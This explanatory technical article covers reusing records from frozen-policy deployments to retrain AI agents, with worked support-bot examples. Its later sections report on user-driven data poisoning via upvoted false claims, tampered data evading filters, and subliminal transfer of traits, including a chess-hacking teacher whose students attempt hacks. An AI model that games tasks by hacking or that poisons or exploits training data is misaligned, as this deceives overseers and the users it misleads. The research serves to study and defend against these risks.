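# Reusing data from fixed-policy deployment to improve datasets, simulators and reward models

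## How fixed-policy deployment and later retraining work

Many AI systems learn in batches. Engineers train a system, deploy it with its behaviour fixed, record what it does and the results, and later use the records to train the next version. News recommenders worked this way a decade ago, and companies now train robots and language-model assistants the same way. The records can enlarge the dataset for the next training run, correct the simulators in which engineers test a system before release, or train a separate model that scores the system's behaviour. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make better choices from numerical scores of how well earlier ones turned out.

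Suppose a customer tells a customer-service agent that the printer has stopped responding. The agent can start a troubleshooting script, ask a yes-or-no question, offer a short list of likely problems, or say that it did not understand. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft support chatbot with these same options. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in a given situation. The policy is often a neural network that gives each action a probability and then samples one using those probabilities. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy from the start of a task to its end, which here is one whole conversation. The *reward* is a number for how well things went, which Microsoft based mainly on the customer's answer when the bot asked whether the solution had helped.

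Most customers never answer that question, so Microsoft's team fitted a second model to the conversations where customers had answered and used it to predict the missing answers. Training on these predictions gave better results on held-out data than training on the raw answers alone. A *reward model* scores behaviour so that the scores can be used to train or select a policy. A *simulator* is a program or learned model that stands in for the real environment, including the people in it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested banking agents in a simulator. A separate language model plays the customer, with a hidden persona and goal, and the agent works on a mock database.

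### One round

The company starts by training a policy on the data it already has, perhaps old chats handled by human staff. This is *offline training*, in which the policy learns from stored data without interacting with customers. The team then checks the policy, freezes it and releases it. During this *fixed-policy deployment*, every customer interacts with the same policy, even if it gives bad advice. The interactions are saved as *deployment records*, and the policy that produced them is their *logging policy*. At the end of the period, the team adds the new records to the old ones and trains again. One pass through this process is a *round*.

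```
records ← existing data
live    ← current system            # e.g. hand-written rules
for each round:
    candidate ← train_offline(records)
    if passes_checks(candidate, live):
        live ← candidate
    batch   ← run(live)             # live does not change during this step
    records ← records + batch       # each record carries live's version
```

The loop is close to the one for robots in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025), but adds a check before a new policy is released. This check matters a lot in a live service. Microsoft's team kept a dashboard that used the logs to estimate how each candidate policy would have performed. Depending on the case, the team released a candidate when it met a preset condition or when a person approved it. They also advised first testing a new policy against the old one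 on randomly divided traffic, because estimates from logs can be wrong.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete account of such a cycle at Airbnb. A language model suggested two replies to each customer, and 40 human support agents marked which was better, whether they used it, whether the documents behind it were relevant and what knowledge was missing. Their marks on more than 5,000 cases became training data. An automatic filter removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the document-search models and 34.5% of those meant for the reply-writing model. The team then retrained the models, tested them on curated sets and put them back into service. This process ran weekly, whereas updates had taken three months when staff labelled logs after the fact. Airbnb's results also support adding each new batch to the old records, as the last line of the loop does,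 instead of replacing them. Compared with training on new records only, training on both raised the precision of the top eight retrieved documents by 8% on historical data and 4% on recent data.

### What a record has to hold

A transcript is not enough. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, built a general logging and learning service at Microsoft around four items: the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which the policy chose that action. With the additions that later systems needed, a useful record for the customer-service agent holds:

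- the situation as the agent saw it, including the conversation so far and any documents it had retrieved
- the actions open to it at that moment
- the action it chose, and the probability the policy gave that action
- the version of the policy, and of any rules that limit it
- the outcome (solved, passed to a human, no answer) and when it arrived
- a key that ties the outcome to the decision

Ordinary logs leave out the probability, but any estimate of how a different policy would have done with the same customers has to weight each record by it.

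Logging is also easy to get wrong. On the MSN home page, which used the service to choose news stories, editors sometimes locked a story in place. A typical log would then record the editors' story, but any probability stored with it would be for the story the algorithm had picked. Agarwal and colleagues also saw systems store a pointer to a database entry instead of the value itself. The entry had changed by training time, so the record described a situation the policy never faced. Their remedy was to record the context, action and probability at the moment of decision and attach the reward afterwards. The timing of rewards also matters, because quick clicks on "clickbait" arrive before slower signs of interest, and a system that trains on whatever has come in will favour clickbait for a while. MSN therefore waited ten minutes for every story before releasing the record for training.

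Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and companies usually generate text with one program and train with another. The two programs can load identical weights and still assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to differences in low-level code, in the order of additions and in numerical precision. The gap is small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports tokens where it reaches 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. Saving the weights and recomputing the probabilities later is therefore a poor substitute for recording them when the model generates the text.

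The policy's version number matters when several versions run at once, because the date of a record then does not identify the policy that produced it. In the 96-robot fleet of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, robots assigned to the same task could be running different versions of the shared policy.

### Between online and offline learning

Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, make the usual distinction between online reinforcement learning, where an agent learns through repeated interaction with its environment, and offline reinforcement learning, where it learns a policy from one fixed dataset. A support agent that adjusted its weights after every conversation would be learning online, while one that trained once on last year's chats, with no further data to come, would be learning offline. The deployment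 cycle uses offline training methods, but the latest policy keeps producing new data.

Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement "growing-batch" in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes call it "multi-batch" in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, and Dong and colleagues call it "batch online". All three freeze the policy while it collects each batch of data, then retrain on the pooled batches. They differ mostly in emphasis. Laroche and Tachet des Combes store each batch together with the policy that produced it, and they also model whether customers turn up, which the others leave out. In their model, the supply of data eventually dries up if each customer, by returning or recommending the service, brings in fewer than one customer for the next batch on average. If the average is above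 one, the supply can grow geometrically, though it can still die out after an unlucky start. A bad frozen policy therefore loses the company some of its next dataset as well as some customers.

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues point out that freezing the policy allows it to be evaluated rigorously between deployments, which is not possible when a system changes with every interaction. They acknowledge that the data is poorer and less varied than an online learner would gather. The policy also tends to overrate actions it has seldom tried, an error that an online learner would soon correct by trying them.

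Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, make a stronger version of this objection. They argue that a collect-train-deploy cycle adapts too slowly when conditions change, and they let a fleet of 16 two-armed robots update a shared policy during use. The policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, typically after only a few hours of real-world interaction. This is good evidence that updating during use can work, at least where people can step in, as they could with these robots. The reason for freezing the policy remains, because a support service with a million customers has nobody watching each conversation, and an untested update would reach people before anyone knew what it did.

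### Counting deployments

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to measure where an algorithm falls between a single frozen release and an update after every action. The measure, *deployment efficiency*, counts how many times the data-collecting policy changes during learning. If an algorithm deploys *I* policies in turn and each collects *B* steps of experience, it has used *I* deployments and *I* × *B* samples. The usual measure, sample efficiency, counts only the total samples, so an algorithm can score well on it and still have a huge *I*.

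Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for simulated robots, collects one sample per policy update, so it takes between 100,000 and 1 million deployments to learn a benchmark task. This is fine in a simulator, where the policy is easy to swap, but in a hospital or a call centre each swap may need a review. Matsushima and colleagues built an alternative that learned four simulated movement tasks from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. After every deployment, it trains several models of how the environment responds and copies the policy that collected the latest data. It then improves the copy on rollouts simulated with those models, in small steps that keep the new policy near situations covered by the data. This method needs far fewer deployments than SAC, but SAC needed clearly fewer samples when allowed to update freely.

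How low can the count go? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, made the question precise. An algorithm has deployment complexity *K* if, after *K* deployments of at most *N* rollouts each, it returns a policy within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. They fix *N* in advance and let it grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, since with exponentially many rollouts one deployment would do. They work with a class of problems in which *d* features describe every situation and action, and a task lasts *H* steps. If each deployment must use a deterministic policy, one that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, the worst case needs on the order of *dH* deployments. If policies may randomise in any way, the worst case still needs on the order of

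*H* / ⌈log_*d*(*NH*)⌉

deployments, which grows with the length of the task.

The support example shows why. An agent that cannot yet get customers past step three of a repair will record hardly any conversations that reach step ten, so training cannot find good choices for that stage. Each deployment extends the records by a few steps. Take *d* = 10, a task of 70 steps and 100,000 rollouts per deployment. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives 10 deployments. Collecting ten times as many rollouts per deployment lowers that only to about 9, so more data per deployment does little to reduce the number of deployments needed. This is a worst case, and Huang and colleagues note that the bound can fall if tasks already start from a wide spread of situations. A company with years of varied support chats is probably in a better position than this worst case.

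### Frozen weights with a changing memory

The policy must not change during deployment, but keeping a neural network's weights fixed does not guarantee this. In July 2026, Tablan and colleagues tested agents whose weights stayed fixed but whose behavior could still change. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" to an external memory, which it could search before acting in later conversations.

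The test had 97 banking tasks, each run four times, and a baseline agent that could search about 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations. With the model Mistral Large, the baseline succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. An agent that learned only whether it had succeeded or failed reached 10.3%, and one that also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure reached 17.0%. For Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%. The gains came from memories accumulated over the runs. On the first run with Mistral, the baseline solved 6 tasks, the agent told only whether it had succeeded solved 5, and the agent given corrections solved 9. By the fourth run, the agent given corrections solved 23, while the baseline had stayed about the same. A real bank should expect smaller gains, because the feedback in this test was always correct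 and the same tasks were repeated.

It makes more sense to count the agent's memory as part of its policy than as part of the situation it responds to. By that count, the agent changed after nearly every conversation, up to 388 times in each condition, and was learning online. Treating the memory as part of the situation is mathematically valid, since the policy is then a fixed function of the customer's message and whatever the memory returns. But the deployment count then stays at one while the success rate rises by more than half, and a check made before release covers behaviour the agent no longer shows.

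Tablan and colleagues also ran the contrasting case, in which they froze each model's finished memory and let the other model read it but not write to it. Mistral Large then succeeded in 28.9% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 31.4%, both above their own baselines. Every attempt used the same memory, so this was fixed-policy deployment in the full sense. As a workable test, a policy is fixed if nothing that carries over from one rollout to the next can alter the agent's choices. The conversation so far does not carry over, so it is part of the situation. A document library that staff edit every day does carry over, and so do the business rules around a model. This is why Karampatziakis and colleagues gave their rules version numbers and suggested labeling each trained model with the version it was trained under.

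### Replacing the model every few hours

A product can also keep its policy strictly fixed and replace it so often that the word loses force. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report shipping a new version of Cursor's coding model as often as every five hours, and MSN's news model changed every five minutes. If each service kept up its fastest pace for a year, the counts would be:

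| System | Time between policies | Changes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb support (Zhao and colleagues) | about a week | about 50 |
| Microsoft support bot (Karampatziakis and colleagues) | about a day | about 365 |
| Cursor's Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | five hours | about 1,750 |
| MSN news (Agarwal and colleagues) | five minutes | about 105,000 |

MSN and SAC have similar counts *I*, but their batch sizes *B* differ greatly. SAC takes one sample from each policy. MSN's page received thousands of requests per second, so even at a thousand per second, a model that was live for five minutes would have received 300,000 requests. We therefore can't tell much about how a system learns from *I* without also knowing *B*.

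All four services meet the definition, since each keeps its policy fixed while collecting a batch of data. Services lower in the table have less time for checking. Cursor runs automated tests on every new version before release. Five hours is enough time for those tests, but not for finding out whether the customer with the printer came back the following week with the same fault.

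## What safe collection guarantees and what it leaves open

Safety is a common reason for freezing a policy during deployment. The argument has three premises, each partly true: the policy that runs is the one the engineers tested, they can inspect the records it produces before training on them, and they can stop a bad update before release.

### Testing, inspecting and stopping

Test results for a frozen policy hold until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates what can happen when a policy keeps learning, using the example of a coding assistant that refuses risky requests. Users who push back on a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so an assistant that learned from their satisfaction would gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacked it.

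But a test covers only a tiny share of what users will ask. Suppose the printer agent gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case. If the service handles a million conversations a week, about 100 customers a week get the dangerous advice. Freezing also prolongs the problem, because the agent repeats its mistake however often customers correct it. The fault might reach 100 people before a new version fixes it if releases are weekly, or 1,300 if they are three months apart. The company can switch the agent off or add a hand-written rule sooner, but a new rule changes the policy and needs its own test.

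Developers can inspect the records before training on them because the records stay in storage until training starts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language models that learn on the job, describes what developers would lose without this pause. At present they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Their safety measures also have a "last-mover advantage", because the model does no later learning that could undo them. A model that learned on the job would learn from whatever the work rewarded. The essay compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

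Nobody can read a million conversations, so companies rely on filters, which mostly catch what someone thought to look for. Even knowing what to look for may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters given a full description of the tampering flagged under 6% of tampered training examples, and that audits after training gave mixed results.

Stopping a bad update is easy if the company has kept the old version. The company can also drop the suspect batch and train again, which is much easier than removing a harmful pattern from trained weights. But a release check only stops the faults it tests for, and rejecting an update leaves the old policy in service, with whatever faults the update would have fixed.

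The safety argument is strong for the deployment itself, since a frozen policy cannot drift from the one engineers tested. It is weaker for the next version because that version learns from records no one has read in full.

### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safely collected" can mean that collecting the records harmed nobody, that the company has permission to use them, or that training on them will do no harm. These are separate properties, as three conversations with the support agent show.

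| Conversation | Harmless to collect | Permitted to use | Harmless to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes the printer of a customer who has opted out of training | yes | no | yes |
| The agent's advice wipes a consenting customer's settings, and the record marks it as a failure | no | yes | yes |
| A consenting user gets the agent to repeat an invented claim and votes for the answer | yes | yes | no |

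Each row has two of the three properties and lacks the third, so no property follows from the other two. The second row matters because a company that threw away every harmful conversation would lose the examples that could teach the next version what to avoid.

Permission to reuse data depends on the terms a user accepted, and companies differ in which data they use for training. OpenAI, for instance, excludes some user data. Users can also withdraw permission later. Deleting a stored conversation is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is hard, and the only sure method is to retrain the model without that conversation.

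### Copying the old policy where records are few

Reinforcement learning researchers often use "safe" more narrowly, to mean that an update is unlikely to perform worse than the policy it replaces. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, gave a simple method for seeking such updates, known as SPIBB. The baseline is the old policy, and "bootstrapping" here means falling back on it.

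The method first counts how many records there are of each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold *m*, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It then adds up the old probabilities of the well-recorded actions and gives the whole amount to whichever of them has the highest estimated value. In symbols, with *x* for the situation, *a* for the action and *N* for the count:

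```
if N(x, a) < m:   π_new(a|x) = π_old(a|x)
otherwise:        the best well-recorded action gets all the
                  probability that π_old gave to well-recorded actions
```

This example uses 200 records of customers whose printer has stopped responding, with *m* set to 50. To keep the example small, the agent makes only one choice per conversation, so an action's value is the share of problems it solved. The last four columns show the probability of each action under the old policy and under three new policies, each trained in a different way.

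| Action | Records | Solved | Old policy | Ordinary training | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the troubleshooting script | 100 | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a yes-or-no question | 70 | 70% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Offer a list of likely problems | 24 | 75% | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Say it did not understand | 6 | 17% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Ordinary training picks the list every time, because its observed success rate of 75% is the highest. But that estimate comes from 24 conversations and has a standard error of about nine percentage points. If the list's true success rate is 60%, ordinary training lowers the agent's overall success rate from about 62% to 60%, while SPIBB raises it to about 67% because it moves probability only between the two actions with plenty of records.

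The looser version in the last column may lower the probability of an action with few records but never raise it, so it can drop "did not understand" after six bad results. Laroche and colleagues proved their guarantee only for the strict version, although the looser one did better in most of their experiments.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true average score is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

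```
ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/m) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − estimated gain
```

Here *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *V* the largest total reward possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy performs than the old one in a model fitted to the records. A higher threshold makes ζ smaller, but it also lets the new policy change fewer actions.

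This bound can be very loose. One of the paper's test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where γ is 0.95. With δ at 0.05 and *m* at 20, the first term of ζ is about 128. A guarantee of losing no more than 128 points is useless here because the total reward cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each move the new policy may change.

The practical case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments. On the grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets, trained on each and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary training improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some moves appeared in the data only once or twice. With the threshold *m* at 20, both versions of SPIBB were safe and came close to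 the best possible score on large datasets. With a low threshold and only ten rollouts, the strict version sometimes scored slightly below the old policy. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), used a threshold of 10 as the best compromise in its experiments.

How much SPIBB helps depends on the old policy's quality. On randomly generated problems with 50 situations, it was the only method tested that stayed safe when the old policy was already very good. When the old policy was bad, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary training did better.

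SPIBB is hard to apply to a support agent because it relies on counting how often each action was taken in the same situation, and hardly any two conversations are the same. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a measure of how close two situations were in position and speed. A text version would need a similar measure for conversations, and its safety would depend on how good that measure was. SPIBB also copies the old agent's harmful actions as faithfully as its useful ones when it has too few examples to judge them. If the old agent gives dangerous advice in 3% of conversations of a certain kind and the records hold only six examples, the strict version keeps giving it 3% of the time.

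### Cautious policies produce narrow data

A cautious policy also affects the next batch of records. Under SPIBB, the agent in the example never starts the troubleshooting script again. If a software update later made the script the best option, the new records would contain no evidence of that. An action the old policy never took has a probability of zero, and copying that policy keeps the probability at zero in every later round.

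The strict version keeps some variety. The agent still offers the list in 12% of conversations, so each further batch of 200 adds about 24 records. After two batches the list has 72 records and passes the threshold, and the agent can adopt it if it still looks best. The looser version can cut the probability of a poorly recorded action to zero after a few bad results, and the agent then collects no more evidence about it. For this reason, Laroche and colleagues suggest that the strict version may be better over repeated batches.

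Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that safe updates can be counterproductive over many rounds because they penalize exploration. They recommend deploying several policies side by side, including a safe older one. A company can then try a new policy on some of its users while limiting the harm from a mistake.

Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, built variety into the training itself. Their method, developed at Siemens for industrial control, fits a model of the machine to the existing records and trains ten policies on rollouts simulated with it. The training objective combines three things:

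- a reward for good performance
- a penalty for actions that look unlikely given what earlier policies did in similar situations, which applies only beyond a set limit
- a bonus for policies that take the machine through different states

The diversity bonus depends on how much the two most similar of the ten policies differ. An average over all pairs would let nine policies stay alike as long as one differed from them. One policy is trained without the bonus, so there is always one trained only for performance and safety. All ten collect the next batch of data.

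The team tested this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with three adjustable settings on a scale from 0 to 100. In one experiment, the policies had to keep every setting between 30 and 70. Cost fell from 216.5 in the initial data to 182.7 after four rounds with the diversity bonus, and to 188.9 without it. The standard errors were 1.2 and 4.8, so the bonus's apparent advantage could easily be chance, especially as each experiment was repeated only a few times (the paper gives both three and six). In another experiment, which used the penalty instead of fixed limits, cost fell from 234.0 to 194.0 with the bonus and 196.8 without. The bonus more clearly improved consistency, as the standard error in the final round was 1.4 with it and 15.2 without.

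These results suggest that variety need not hurt performance, but they only partly address safety. The reported costs are for the one policy that was exempt from the bonus. In a real factory the other nine would also run the machine, and the paper does not report the costs of their exploration. The penalty also weakens over time because it compares actions with past behaviour, and more actions count as normal as the records become more varied. Fixed limits such as 30 to 70 do not loosen, but someone has to know where to set them.

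### Poisoning by ordinary users

Everything so far assumes that the records were made in good faith. *Data poisoning* means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can do this with only a prompt box and voting buttons, without access to the company's systems. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for the answer when it does. This harms nobody during the conversation, but it does harm if the company trains on the vote and the model repeats the claim to other people.

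The team tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a release check based on such a test would not have detected the problem.

A larger pool of honest feedback gave little protection against poisoning. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples diluted with 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a service does not become safe from this attack just by growing.

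The effect varied much more when the model answered in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tests but mostly went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its open-ended answers were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. The attack was also weaker with a training method that compares pairs of answers. The researchers could not test the private safeguards of commercial services, which may block some of these attacks.

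Freezing the policy helps here because the whole batch is available before training starts. A company can look for accounts that keep voting for the same unusual claim and limit how many votes it takes from each. Someone with many accounts could get around this limit, and it would not correct biased ratings from sincere users.

### Traits that survive filtering

Records can also carry something harmful when nobody has tampered with them. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a second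 model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student names cats more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher produced data for a Qwen student. Their explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

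A deployment cycle often meets this condition, since a company may build several versions of its agent from one base model. If each version continues from the last one's weights, it inherits the old traits anyway. The risk is greater when a company is trying to remove a trait. Suppose the support agent has a habit of pushing paid repairs. The team discards its weights, removes every conversation that mentions paid repairs and trains the base model on the rest. Subliminal learning could bring some of the habit back. None of the experiments described here used real deployment records, so how often this would happen is unknown.

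Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits closer to real faults. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and trained students only on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a player could win only by hacking. Students trained on that teacher's numbers attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the original model.

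These two results overstate the risk from ordinary records, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. With text only, passing on the French habit took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the student ended at 8.5%. A test with plain text answers to everyday instructions is closer to a support service. After training on 11,000 answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, students improved at this from 27.3% to 44.1%, although the filtered answers had nothing to do with counting or spelling. Students that learned from the original model's answers did not improve.

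Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a common method called LoRA), but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it when they trained all the weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker. Among students that ended with a stronger preference than any control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. The models were very small, so the result may not carry over to commercial ones, but it shows that the effect is not limited to LoRA.

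The fragility that Nief and colleagues found also makes the effect harder to catch before release. One of their student models learned a preference for wolves while training with a standard system prompt (the fixed instructions placed before a conversation). When tested with the same prompt, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training. With an empty prompt, it did so in only 12.9%. A company could miss most of such a change if it tested its new agent without the exact instructions used in its live service.

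## Distribution shift between old records and a new policy

A new policy is worth training only if it will behave differently from the old one, but the more it differs, the less engineers can learn about it from the old records. *Coverage* is how much of the range of situations and actions the new policy would produce is included in the records. Where coverage is poor, training and evaluation depend on guesses, and collecting more records from the old policy may not help.

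### Four ways the data can shift

How often a given record turns up in the log is the product of four quantities:

```
frequency of a record =  how often the situation arises
                       × the policy's probability of choosing the action
                       × the probability of the outcome, given both
                       × the probability that the log keeps the case
```

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Any one of the four quantities can change while the others stay the same.

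| What shifts | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|
| The situations met | The new agent gets more customers past step three of a repair, so it meets late-stage faults that the old agent hardly ever reached |
| The actions chosen | The new agent offers a list of likely problems in 80% of conversations, where the old one did so in 5% |
| The environment over time | The printer maker changes its software, and the troubleshooting script stops working |
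| The cases recorded | Only customers who answer the closing question have a known outcome, and unhappy customers answer more often |

A shift in actions is the easiest to correct if the log records the old policy's action probabilities. It often leads to a shift in situations, because the agent's early choices affect which problems it meets later. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a policy can transfer well to a new hospital at first and then fail because its choices bring patients into states its model has not seen. A reward model has a similar problem when it scores replies unlike those it was trained on.

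Reweighting old records cannot detect later changes in the environment, some of which the agent itself may cause. If the script stopped working this March, for example, last year's records will not show it, however they are weighted. To check for such changes, Zhao recommends splitting the data by date, training the policy on older records and testing it on newer ones. A random split hides the change because it puts records from both periods in both the training and test sets.

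Selective recording can distort even a simple success rate. Suppose an agent solves the customer's problem in 600 of 1,000 conversations, and the log records an outcome only when the customer answers a closing question. If 10% of the customers whose problems were solved answer it and 40% of the others do, the log holds 60 successes and 160 failures, so the success rate appears to be 27% instead of 60%. Such figures are safe for comparing two agents only if each group of customers answers at the same rate for both agents.

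### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from records that another policy made. A common method multiplies each reward by an *importance weight*, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write the estimate as

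```
V = (1/n) · Σ  [ π_new(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ|xᵢ) ] · rᵢ
```

where *x* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *n* the number of records. An action that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes chose every action that the new one might choose, and if nothing else has shifted.

Let action A be the troubleshooting script and B the list of likely problems. The old agent chose A 95% of the time and B 5%, and the new one would choose A 20% of the time and B 80%. Each A record then has a weight of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and each B record a weight of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Out of 1,000 records, about 50 are B records, and they account for 80% of the total weight.

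The *effective sample size* is roughly how many records from the new policy itself would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, derive the usual approximation, which scales the weights to average 1 and then divides the number of records by the average squared weight. Here the weights already average 1:

```
average squared weight = 0.95 × 0.21² + 0.05 × 16² ≈ 12.84
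effective sample size  = 1,000 / 12.84 ≈ 78
```

The 1,000 records therefore carry about as much information on the new agent as 78 of its own conversations would.

That figure applies to a slightly different formula, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. Suppose A solves 60% of problems and B solves 70%, so the new agent's true success rate is 68%. If the log happens to hold 60 records of B instead of 50, the first formula's estimate rises to about 79%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is then 1,158, brings it back to 68%. The standard error is about nine percentage points with the first formula and five with the second. A thousand conversations with the new agent would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

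Elvira and colleagues call the approximation a practical rule of thumb with weak foundations. It uses only the weights, not the rewards, so its value can be the same for an outcome that is estimated well and one that is estimated terribly.

### When the old policy never chose an action

The rule also fails when the old agent never chose an action that the new agent would often choose. If the old agent always chose A, all 1,000 records have the same weight, 0.2. Scaling turns every weight into 1, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, even though the log has no records of B, which the new agent would choose 80% of the time. If A solves 60% of problems, the new agent could solve anywhere from 12%, if B never works, to 92%, if B always does. A million more records from the old agent would make the estimate for A more precise but would not narrow that range. Checking the average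 weight before scaling does catch the problem, because it should be about 1 and here it is 0.2.

In the importance-weighting formula, an action with no records contributes zero, which can be a good or bad score depending on how the engineers number the rewards. If a solved problem scores 1 and an unsolved one 0, every unrecorded action counts as a failure, but if they score 0 and −1, it counts as a success. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy has a true score of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one takes unrecorded actions 60% of the time. If each of those actions earns −1, the formula leaves out 0.6 of the loss and scores both policies at −0.1. Training can then return the bad policy even with unlimited data.

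They compare three remedies:

- Forbid actions that the old policy never took. This removes the bias, but the new policy can then never use an unrecorded action, however good. After several rounds, the live system may also have to run every earlier policy to work out which actions it may take.
- Predict the missing rewards with a model, which is only as good as the model's guesses about actions it has no data on.
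- Allow only policies that seldom take unrecorded actions. Sachdeva and colleagues found this option particularly effective, and it is cheap to run.

All three work around the gap in the data. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that fills it. The method uses the log for actions that the old policy took and tries the others live, in as few trials as it can. A support service could do this by offering the list to a small random share of customers in the next round.

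### Long conversations

Everything above treats a conversation as one decision. When the agent makes several, the weight of the whole conversation is the product of the weights at each step, so small differences between the old and new agents compound. Suppose the old agent chooses evenly between two actions at every step, and the new one chooses them 75% and 25% of the time. Then 1,000 records are worth 800 for a single decision, about 107 for ten decisions, and about 12 for twenty.

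Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a policy to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, then tried to evaluate it on 3,855 other patients. The policy always recommended exactly one of 25 treatments, so a patient's record counted only if the doctors had made the same choice every time. On average, that left 25 patients. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment for each kind of patient left only 167. The remaining patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group.

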